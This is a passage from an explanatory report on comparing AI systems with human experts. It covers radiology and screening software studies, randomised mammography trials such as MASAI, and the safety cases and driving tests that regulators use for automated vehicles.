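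The significance test's result applies only to the four radiologists in the study, because the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the X-rays but not the radiologists. The four scored between 0.356 and 0.442, so a different four could easily have closed the 0.05 gap with the software.

### Google's mammography system

Google's claim about breast cancer rested on stronger evidence. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a program's readings with the decisions radiologists had made in practice, using a large representative set of British mammograms and an enriched American set. The program's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' in the American data and 1.2 points lower in the British data. Its false negative rate was 9.4 and 2.7 points lower, respectively.

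The British gains were modest. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the program would raise about 120 fewer false alarms than the radiologists and find one or two more cancers. The size of its advantage depended heavily on which country's radiologists and patients the researchers studied.

In a separate reader study, the program outperformed all six radiologists, with an AUC 0.115 higher than their average. The researchers also simulated the British system, in which two people read each mammogram, and found that the program cut the second reader's work by 88% with non-inferior performance. A simulation can't show how the remaining readers would behave once they knew a program was doing most of the second readings, which is one reason for the trials in the next section.

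The best-known criticism concerned transparency. Haibe-Kains, Greene and colleagues (2020) accepted that the study showed the potential of such software, but argued that the absence of code and details of its methods "undermines its scientific value". Their objection was that other scientists could not check the numbers properly, not that the numbers were wrong. By contrast, outside researchers could reanalyse the published ratings behind Microsoft's claim of parity in translation and have the same translations judged again.

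A hospital can find out whether a program works without seeing the code, if the developer lets it run the program on the hospital's own images. The code is more useful for finding out why the program works and whether something in the study's design inflated its score.

### Why doctors may do worse in a study than at work

The Stanford radiologists saw one frontal X-ray per patient and no medical history. At work they would often have had a side view, which Rajpurkar and colleagues say is necessary for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses. The program didn't have this information either, but only the radiologists were at a disadvantage without it, because they routinely use it and the program was built to read a single frontal image. The lung cancer review discussed earlier found the same weakness in many studies that claim software equals doctors.

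An unusual share of disease in the test images can also change how doctors read them. A radiologist who normally sees one cancer in every 170 mammograms may become more suspicious on finding one in every three. This would tend to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so it doesn't always make doctors look worse overall, but their results in the study may not match their performance at work.

The FDA also warns that doctors may read images differently in a study because they know that no patient's care depends on their answers. A radiologist with 300 study images to finish by the evening has less reason to look twice at a faint shadow than one whose patient is waiting for a result.

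The FDA guidance names these problems without estimating their size, so nobody can correct for them by adding a few points to the doctors' scores. Comparing software with past clinical decisions, as McKinney and colleagues did, avoids most of them but can underrate the software, because doctors usually order a biopsy only when they suspect cancer. If the software flags a woman with cancer whom the doctors cleared, and her cancer isn't found during the follow-up period, the study will count a correct answer as a false alarm.

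### What flatters the software

Software does best on images that resemble the ones it learned from. CheXNet's test X-rays came from the same collection as its training data, though from different patients. The Stanford radiologists were reading images from an institution other than their own.

Software can learn to recognise something about the hospital instead of the disease. If a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to walk, a program can learn to associate images from those machines with disease. It will then do well on new patients at that hospital and worse at a hospital that uses the machines differently. External testing, which uses images from places that supplied no training data, can expose this problem. McKinney and colleagues did some external testing and reported evidence that their system could generalise from British to American patients.

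Some software can score well without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an abnormality was present. In one group of 452 questions, the right answer was always yes. A medical language model that received only the text scored 91.8% on these, higher than Gemma-4-26B, a Google model that was also given the X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, another system that received the images, answered yes to every question.

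The researchers then asked the same questions but replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite finding. A system that relied on the image should have changed its answer. Even the four systems that clearly used the images repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

The researchers also tested people on 200 cases in which yes and no were equally common, so that always answering yes would score only 50%. The two radiologists who read this set scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. A company could have made a model that never saw an X-ray look like an expert by publishing only the results for the 452 questions.

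### Commercial products against 204 radiologists

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, published in 2023, compared eight commercial products with 204 radiologists from 11 countries, a much larger sample of the profession than four or six radiologists. The images were mammograms, ordinary chest X-rays and fluorograms, a form of chest X-ray used in mass screening. Two experienced radiologists agreed on the reference standard, using laboratory tests and follow-up examinations where applicable.

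| Measure | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 91% |
| Specificity | 93% | 90% |

Among 100 patients with disease and 100 without, the software would miss 20 more cases than radiologists and raise three fewer false alarms. The result also depended on which radiologists were compared, since on mammograms the software was non-inferior to the least experienced radiologists but worse than radiologists overall.

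For ordinary chest X-rays, the study concludes both that radiologists were more accurate than the software and that the software was non-inferior to them. Both can be true if the non-inferiority margin is wide enough, as with machine C in the first section. But a hospital manager who read only the second conclusion would wrongly think the software was as accurate as the radiologists.

The study recommends using software as a first reader for common examinations to reduce radiologists' workload. That could be reasonable if a radiologist still read every image afterwards. But a sensitivity of 71% would be alarming if no radiologist checked the images the software classified as normal.

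### General-purpose models on hard cases

CheXNet and Google's system each did one job, but doctors and patients now also upload scans to general-purpose chatbots. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models, four radiologists and four trainees on the same 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each reader had to name a single diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

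| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Two radiologists chose cases that would separate experts from novices, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on routine scans. But they also chose cases with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, which made the lack of medical history less of a handicap.

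The models improved quickly. Datta and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model, tested two months later, scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

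The claim that Gemini surpassed trainees is less secure, because the trainees' overall score of 45% looks wrong. The original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, those figures give 56%. With that score, the trainees would have beaten Gemini's web result and roughly tied with its other one. An error of this size would not change the comparison between Gemini and the radiologists, whose scores were much further apart.

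A second version of the test has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

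An example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose a fully confident answer gains ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, and admitting to not knowing scores zero. A radiologist and a model each get 110 of the 200 cases right with full confidence. The radiologist is confidently wrong on ten and admits to not knowing the other 80, for a score of 1,000. The model guesses confidently on its remaining 90 and gets them all wrong, for a score of 200.

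Whether the models are near parity therefore depends on how a hospital would use them. A wrong guess may waste only a little time if a radiologist checks every answer, but if nobody does, the model needs to identify the cases it should hand over. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at this, although it did not lead on accuracy or on the main score. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are slightly out of date.

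Radiology also seems harder for such models than other fields of medicine. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the average accuracy score was 0.646 for radiology cases, the lowest of any specialty, compared with 0.949 for neurology. These scores don't show whether the radiology cases would also have been harder for doctors.

Specialised programs need their own comparisons with radiologists, because the chatbots' results do not establish what they can do. *RADAR*, one such program, was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations to recognise 146 kinds of finding.

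### Software that reports normal X-rays alone

Many chest X-rays show nothing important, so a hospital could save a lot of work by letting software report those and sending the rest to a radiologist. The software would only have to recognise when it could safely rule out disease, without diagnosing anything. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether British hospitals could report normal X-rays this way, without a radiologist.

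To judge software that clears X-rays without a radiologist reading them, a hospital needs to know how many X-rays it would clear and how many of those show a significant abnormality. Sensitivity and specificity across all X-rays are not enough. Suppose that, out of 1,000 X-rays, a cautious setting clears 300, of which three show a significant abnormality, and a looser setting clears 450, of which 15 do. The looser setting spares radiologists another 150 X-rays but misses another 12 that show a significant abnormality.

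The human baseline is what radiologists would have found in the same X-rays that the software cleared. At the looser setting, the software missed 15 abnormalities. If radiologists would have missed ten of those too, the looser setting results in five fewer detections, but if they would have missed only one, it results in 14 fewer. Readers can't tell how many detections were lost from a study that reports only the software's misses.

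Some misses also matter much more than others. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), three chest radiologists sorted X-rays into five groups: normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent and critical. This lets researchers treat a missed old rib fracture differently from a missed collapsed lung. The study used consecutive X-rays from two medical centres over two weeks, excluding some, such as children's and bedside X-rays. This gives a more realistic mix of patients than an enriched set, but fewer of the rare, dangerous cases that a hospital would most want to know about.

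A panel of chest radiologists is a demanding reference standard, but it can't find a tumour that doesn't show up on an X-ray. This doesn't matter much when researchers are testing whether software misses more than radiologists do on the same image. To find out whether a cleared patient is healthy, they need CT scans or later medical records.

Replacing one of two readers is a less drastic change. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) examines this with stored X-rays and a non-inferiority design. One listed affiliation is LPIXEL, which sells medical imaging software, so an independent repeat would be valuable. A second reader could catch some of the software's misses, but a radiologist who knows the software has already cleared an image may look at it less carefully. A study can't measure that effect if it combines the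 software's answers with readings that radiologists made before the software arrived.

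## Trials and routine use in medical screening

Trials and records of routine use can show how doctors behave once software is part of their daily work, how many healthy patients they call back for tests, and how much disease appears later in people they cleared. A reader study can't show these things because it only measures how accurately software and doctors interpret stored images. Findings from trials and routine use have sometimes contradicted encouraging earlier studies, as happened with two kinds of screening software that US regulators approved in the 1990s.

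### Cervical slides with and without a human reader

In 1995 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scans cervical smears for abnormal cells, for rechecking slides that laboratory staff had already judged normal. Its maker, NeoPath, wanted it to do the first check as well. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that the FDA's advisers recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading by staff. NeoPath supplied new data, and the FDA approved the wider use in May 1998. According to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, the study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and the machine produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than the usual practice at the time.

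The approval notice, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows the machine to mark up to 25% of eligible slides as needing no further review, so these could go into storage without anybody looking at them. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual reading, and laboratories may not use it on slides they consider high-risk. No US law on cervical smears set human parity as the standard, but the FDA's advisers had in effect asked for evidence of it.

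*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) later tested AutoPap's successor FocalPoint and a rival machine in Greater Manchester. Staff read about two-thirds of the 72,837 samples analysed both in the ordinary way and with a machine's help, and the worse result determined the woman's care. This protected women from a miss by either method and let the researchers see what each would have missed alone.

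With a machine's help, staff looked at 10 or 22 small areas that the machine had picked out, and checked the whole slide only if one seemed abnormal. They could read 60–80% more slides a day this way, but they found 8% fewer cases of disease serious enough to treat, a loss of 6.3 percentage points in sensitivity. Most earlier studies had found more abnormalities with automation, but Kitchener and colleagues point out that many of those studies used outdated machines, compared different kinds of slide or had no biopsy results.

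In most of the missed cases, the machine had picked out the abnormal cells but the person reviewing them had failed to recognise them. FocalPoint did much better when it worked alone. It marked 22% of slides as needing no review, and these contained only 3.1% of the serious disease that the trial detected, compared with about 22% if it had picked the slides at random. Among routine screening samples, the share was below 1%. Because staff had also read these slides, the figures are a good estimate of how much serious disease a laboratory would miss by leaving them unread.

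The 8% loss is therefore evidence against one way of combining a person with a machine, but only weak evidence against the 1998 permission to leave some slides unread. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing machine-assisted reading but thought automatic clearance deserved further consideration.

Newer software has produced similar results on normal slides. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, human readers confirmed more than 99% of the results the software had called normal. This figure is less impressive given how common normal slides are, as they made up more than 90% of the slides in the Manchester trial. Hologic submitted one of the newer systems, Genius, to the FDA as software "to assist in review", asking for less independence than AutoPap received in 1998.

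### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that fewer than 5% of mammography providers adopted it at first, but that use rose sharply once Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid more for mammograms read with it. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

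Two large studies of routine use found no benefit. The first, by Fenton, Taplin, Carney and others, appeared in 2007 and covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that seven of the facilities used computer-aided detection software. Those seven found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they introduced it and 4.20 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the facilities, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, so radiologists who used it were worse at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it.

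The second study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), covered 323,973 women. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that the study found a sensitivity of 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and a specificity of 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* put the software's cost at $400 million a year.

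Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between clinics or patients may have hidden a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up in this many mammograms. A plausible reason for the lack of a measured benefit is that useful marks were too rare. Suppose the software marks a healthy spot on half of all mammograms and, in every 1,000 women, marks one cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. The radiologist then has to dismiss about 500 false marks without dismissing the useful one.

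The same kind of software did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a 2008 report of a trial with 31,057 women in England, compared Britain's usual two readers with one reader using the software. Nearly all the women received both kinds of reading. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with the software found 198 (87.2%). The single reader recalled 3.9% of women for further tests, compared with 3.4% for the pair.

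The American studies tested whether one radiologist did better with the software than without it, and the English trial tested whether one radiologist with the software could match two radiologists. Software can fail the first test and still come close to passing the second, especially if another radiologist adds little.

### Eye disease: fixed targets instead of doctors

Software has replaced the doctor's reading in some screening for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program called IDx-DR to work without a doctor. Its maker takes on liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

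In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites to test the IDx-DR software. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography photographed the participants' eyes after four hours' training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina, which expert graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin used to set the reference standard. The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked until the results were final.

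| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The specificity result is clearly above its target, but the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The trial's statistical test used lower figures, and to succeed, the trial had to show that the software exceeded 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to show that the true sensitivity was above 75%.

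The targets were not doctors' scores, so software could meet them and still be much worse than local eye doctors, or miss them and still be better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. These figures suggest that IDx-DR is at least competitive with ophthalmologists, but they come from other patients, and a doctor grading good photographs might do better.

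A fixed target at least doesn't become easier to meet where the local doctors are bad. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the realistic alternative to the software is no examination. But an ophthalmologist may also check for more than diabetic damage. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, because its task did not include those diseases.

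The trial also showed that laboratory results can overstate how well software performs in clinics. An almost identical version had found 97% of cases on stored images, ten percentage points more than IDx-DR found in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photography and a less selected group of patients.

In a later study of patients in the Dutch Hoorn Diabetes Care System, IDx-DR's measured sensitivity depended on how specialists graded the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that it was 91% under one widely used grading system and 68% under another, for the same patients and photographs. Only the first figure would meet the FDA trial's target of 85%.

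Some national and regional programmes use software to reduce the number of photographs that people must grade. Since the early 2010s, Scotland's programme has used software to clear photographs that show no sign of disease, leaving people to grade the rest. In Spain, a study of more than 42,000 patients compared general practitioners' results before and after the introduction of a program called NaIA-RD. The doctors detected more disease with its help and kept a high specificity. The researchers also estimated that letting the software work alone would cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter. The human baseline was a general practitioner, and an ophthalmologist would have been harder to match.

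### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence on current mammography software comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

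The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers a radiologist missed, and others grew after the mammogram. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and have higher death rates, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. If software caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, the interval cancer rate should rise.

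The full trial's cancer detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The false positive rates come from *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP).

| Measure | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
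| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the software group could have up to 1.2 times the control group's rate of interval cancers. At the control group's rate, that would allow about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software group narrowly passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.2, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

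The trial did not show that the software reduced interval cancers. The two rates correspond to about 82 women in the software group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the difference, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The RACGP article treats the best estimate as an established effect when it describes women in the software group as 12% less likely to receive a diagnosis in the years after screening.

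The software group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, without a significance test, but the counts do make it less likely that the software group's average conceals an increase in the most dangerous cancers.

The benefit to the health service is more certain. The position paper reports a 44% reduction in readings. Two radiologists reading mammograms from 1,000 women make 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut would remove about 880. The software thus replaced most of the second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, with the software's risk estimate and marks available. MASAI shows that one or two radiologists with software can match two without it, but it does not directly measure how the software would perform alone.

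#### Where the extra cancers came from

The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. In the trial, sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The two rates in the table add up to 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 6.76 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the groups almost equally likely to have cancer, so the difference of 1.2 per 1,000 needs an explanation.

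Some of the difference may be due to chance. Radiologists using the software may also have found slow-growing cancers early that, in the control group, would be found at the next screening or later. Or the extra cancers may include some that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women because it leads to unnecessary treatment, such as surgery.

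Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even if that fall is real, most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. If the other 1.2 per 1,000 were all overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the software group's sensitivity to about 77% and shrink its advantage from almost seven percentage points to about three.

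The European panel thinks a genuine benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An invasive cancer has grown into the surrounding tissue, so it is more likely to become dangerous than one still confined to a duct. But early detection and overdiagnosis would both produce small cancers that have not spread. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish the two, because if the software had found cancers early, the control group should have more cancers at the next round. Overdiagnosis would be the more likely explanation if the control group never caught up.

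In an earlier MASAI analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists with software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. They recalled 2.2% and 2.0% of women, respectively. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. A health service with only these figures would have known that radiologists using the software were finding enough cancers, but would have had to wait for later results to learn whether they were missing the ones that mattered most.

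### Assistance, replacement and a third reader

Germany's PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its setting, a national programme in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists could use viewing software that labelled some mammograms as normal and warned them if they were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. A woman was in the software group if at least one of her two radiologists used it.

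Of 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 were in the software group. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review, reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, about one more per 1,000 (17.6%) than in the control group, and recalled a smaller share of women. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, some of the gain could come from differences in radiologists or mammograms between the groups. A similar rise in detection in MASAI, where researchers assigned women at random, makes the gain more credible.

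In PRAIM, two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the study is good evidence for buying the software but weak evidence for employing fewer radiologists.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. All three readers worked separately, so researchers could compare different combinations of them on the same women. But, like a simulation, this design can't show how a radiologist would work if the software were the only other reader.

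Fully replacing the second reader with software would go further than MASAI did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation of this with a Google system, using 115,973 mammograms from five English screening services. Replacing the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The study also compared the software with the first human reader, accepting a shortfall of up to 5%. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the software and 43.7% for the reader, while specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the reader.

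Those sensitivities are much lower than the Swedish ones mainly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers found at the next screening round. Many of those cancers would have been too small to see, or absent, at the first round. Longer follow-up lowers the measured sensitivity of programs and doctors alike, so a regulator should not compare a program's figure from one study with doctors' figures from another.

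The five studies of breast-screening software that bear on the second reader's job differ in what they changed:

| Study | How researchers compared the methods | Radiologists per mammogram with software |
|---|---|---|
| English trial, 2008 | nearly all women received both methods | one |
| MASAI | random assignment | one or two, depending on risk |
| PRAIM | radiologists chose when to use software | two |
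| ScreenTrustCAD | all readers assessed the same women | two |
| Google system in England | simulation with past mammograms | one |

### Other scanners, other patients and no reader at all

The Google researchers also ran their software at 12 English sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. It worked technically, but the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram. A hospital using the old threshold would not have got the accuracy measured on stored images. A silent trial like this costs little, and every hospital could run one before relying on a new program.

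The software's performance can also depend on the type of scanner. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) examined 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, Philips and GE machines and found considerable variation. But screening had found only 115 cancers in the whole group. If these were spread evenly across the mammograms, about 26 would have come from the GE machines, too few to measure sensitivity precisely on them.

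MASAI tested one company's software in one country, but its human baseline seems fairly typical of European screening with two readers. Sensitivity was 73.8% in its control group and 69.9–71.7% in the German programme for 2011–2016. The result is less useful in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to remove. MASAI's results were encouraging for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see and whose results an average could easily have hidden. Sensitivity in this group was 71.1% with the software and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

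Over time, radiologists may also look less carefully at mammograms that software has rated low-risk. MASAI's results include any such effect during the 20 months in which women joined the trial, but not after ten years of use or among radiologists who have trained and worked only with the software.

No trial described here let software clear a mammogram without a person reading it. The obvious way to test this is to take women whose mammograms MASAI's software rates lowest-risk, randomly assign them to have one radiologist or none read their mammograms, and compare the number of interval cancers in the two groups. Few of these women would have cancer, so the trial would probably have to be much larger than MASAI to detect a small increase in interval cancers. It could not take place in routine American screening, where the law requires a physician to interpret every mammogram.

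## Driving tests and computer models of a careful driver

Silent trials, like the one at English breast-screening sites, are less informative on the road. A developer can have software make decisions without acting on them while a person drives, but other drivers respond to the person, so nobody learns what would have happened if the software had braked or swerved. Until a driverless car has its own crash record, regulators have to judge it mainly from simulation, track tests and road trials with a safety driver.

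### The safety case

A developer can simulate a million versions of a pedestrian stepping into the road, but the simulated cameras may detect the pedestrian better than real ones would. A track test uses real cameras, real brakes and a dummy pedestrian, but there may be time for only a few hundred runs. Road trials involve real people, who rarely step out in front of the car during the assessment.

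The 2026 UN rules require the manufacturer to bring this evidence together in a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at unlit crossings. It might argue that the car stops in simulation and that the simulation is accurate. It would then need track tests to support the second point. If the simulated car stopped from 30 mph in 14 metres and the real one took 16, any simulated stop from that speed with less than two metres to spare would be a collision in reality.

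Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". Under the draft that Sidley analysed, regulators could also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal on how assessors should choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. Assessors could start from the claims in the safety case and test the car inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions it was built for. Their choice of scenarios matters because a manufacturer that picked every scenario would have an incentive to pick ones its car could handle.

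Britain already uses safety cases in its pilot trials of driverless vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a pilot vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Officials assess this by reviewing the safety case, and may also ask to see the system drive. Once a pilot is running, the company must report certain events, such as collisions, to officials within 24 hours of learning about them.

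A safety case has no score, so two regulators could read the same one and reach different verdicts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a UN meeting in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A 2022 EU regulation sets a numerical target, in accidents per hour of driving, but *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, warns that it is hard to prove that a system has met such a target. The argument for parity with a careful driver therefore usually rests on how the car behaves, or on how it compares with a simulated driver in an emergency.

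### A driving test for machines

Britain has started with how automated vehicles behave. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles, have adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners to these vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles*, the agencies intend to use it first for companies that apply to run pilots, and the government expects it to support full authorisation later.

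DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes the drive that would-be examiners must take. It lasts about 45 minutes, covers various roads and traffic conditions, and includes one reversing manoeuvre. For about five minutes, the candidate also talks through what they observe, which risks they are prioritising and how they plan to respond. The learner's test is slightly shorter, at 38 to 40 minutes according to DVSA's *Car driving test*. The Dutch definition of a careful and competent driver uses a similar human baseline, a person good enough to train as an examiner.

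The British draft principles also focus on behaviour. Officials identified five themes in what the public and other respondents described as careful and competent driving, and wrote one or more principles for each.

| Theme | What the draft asks of the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Vehicle control | drive smoothly and stably, even during unexpected events |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | predict and detect hazards, and act in time to avoid or reduce harm |
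| Obeying traffic rules | follow traffic law, the Highway Code and temporary restrictions |
| Interaction with other road users | behave predictably, signal clearly and take care around people most at risk |
| Adaptability to road conditions | adjust to the road and weather, and keep safe margins |

Two further principles deal with problems specific to machines. A vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design, and its designers should account for the territory where it will operate. The draft leaves explainability, or whether anyone can find out why the car did something, to other parts of the scheme.

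An assessor can notice on the first drive that a car follows too closely, long before it hits anything. But a drive of this length is too short to measure how often a car injures people. The American rate for human drivers used earlier is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A car with a thousand times that rate would still have about a 99% chance of completing a 15-mile drive without injuring anyone.

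An examiner has to infer from good driving on one route that the candidate will drive well elsewhere. With people, this inference relies on abilities that the test barely checks. A learner who stops for an ordinary pedestrian will almost certainly stop for one carrying a mattress, and knows that a child may follow a ball into the road even if no ball appears during the test. A program might recognise every ordinary pedestrian on the route but mistake the one carrying a mattress for a harmless object. Because an examiner can't assume that a machine has these abilities, a faultless 45-minute test is weaker evidence of a machine's safety than of a person's.

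Machines are easier to test in other ways. An assessor can repeat a drive hundreds of times, at night and in rain, which no human candidate would tolerate. A good drive is also evidence about every car with the same hardware and software, though any fault the assessor misses will be in all of them too.

The assessor can read a log of what the car detected and when, instead of listening to a spoken commentary. This may be impossible with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group examine such systems, partly because it is hard to see how they make decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

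A behavioural test is therefore much better at rejecting a bad car than at proving that a car is as safe as a careful driver.

### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, which the UN forum approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. Some of its requirements are numerical, such as the minimum following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h in the original text, available on Lexploria. In conditions that the regulation doesn't specify, the system must drive at least as well as a careful human.

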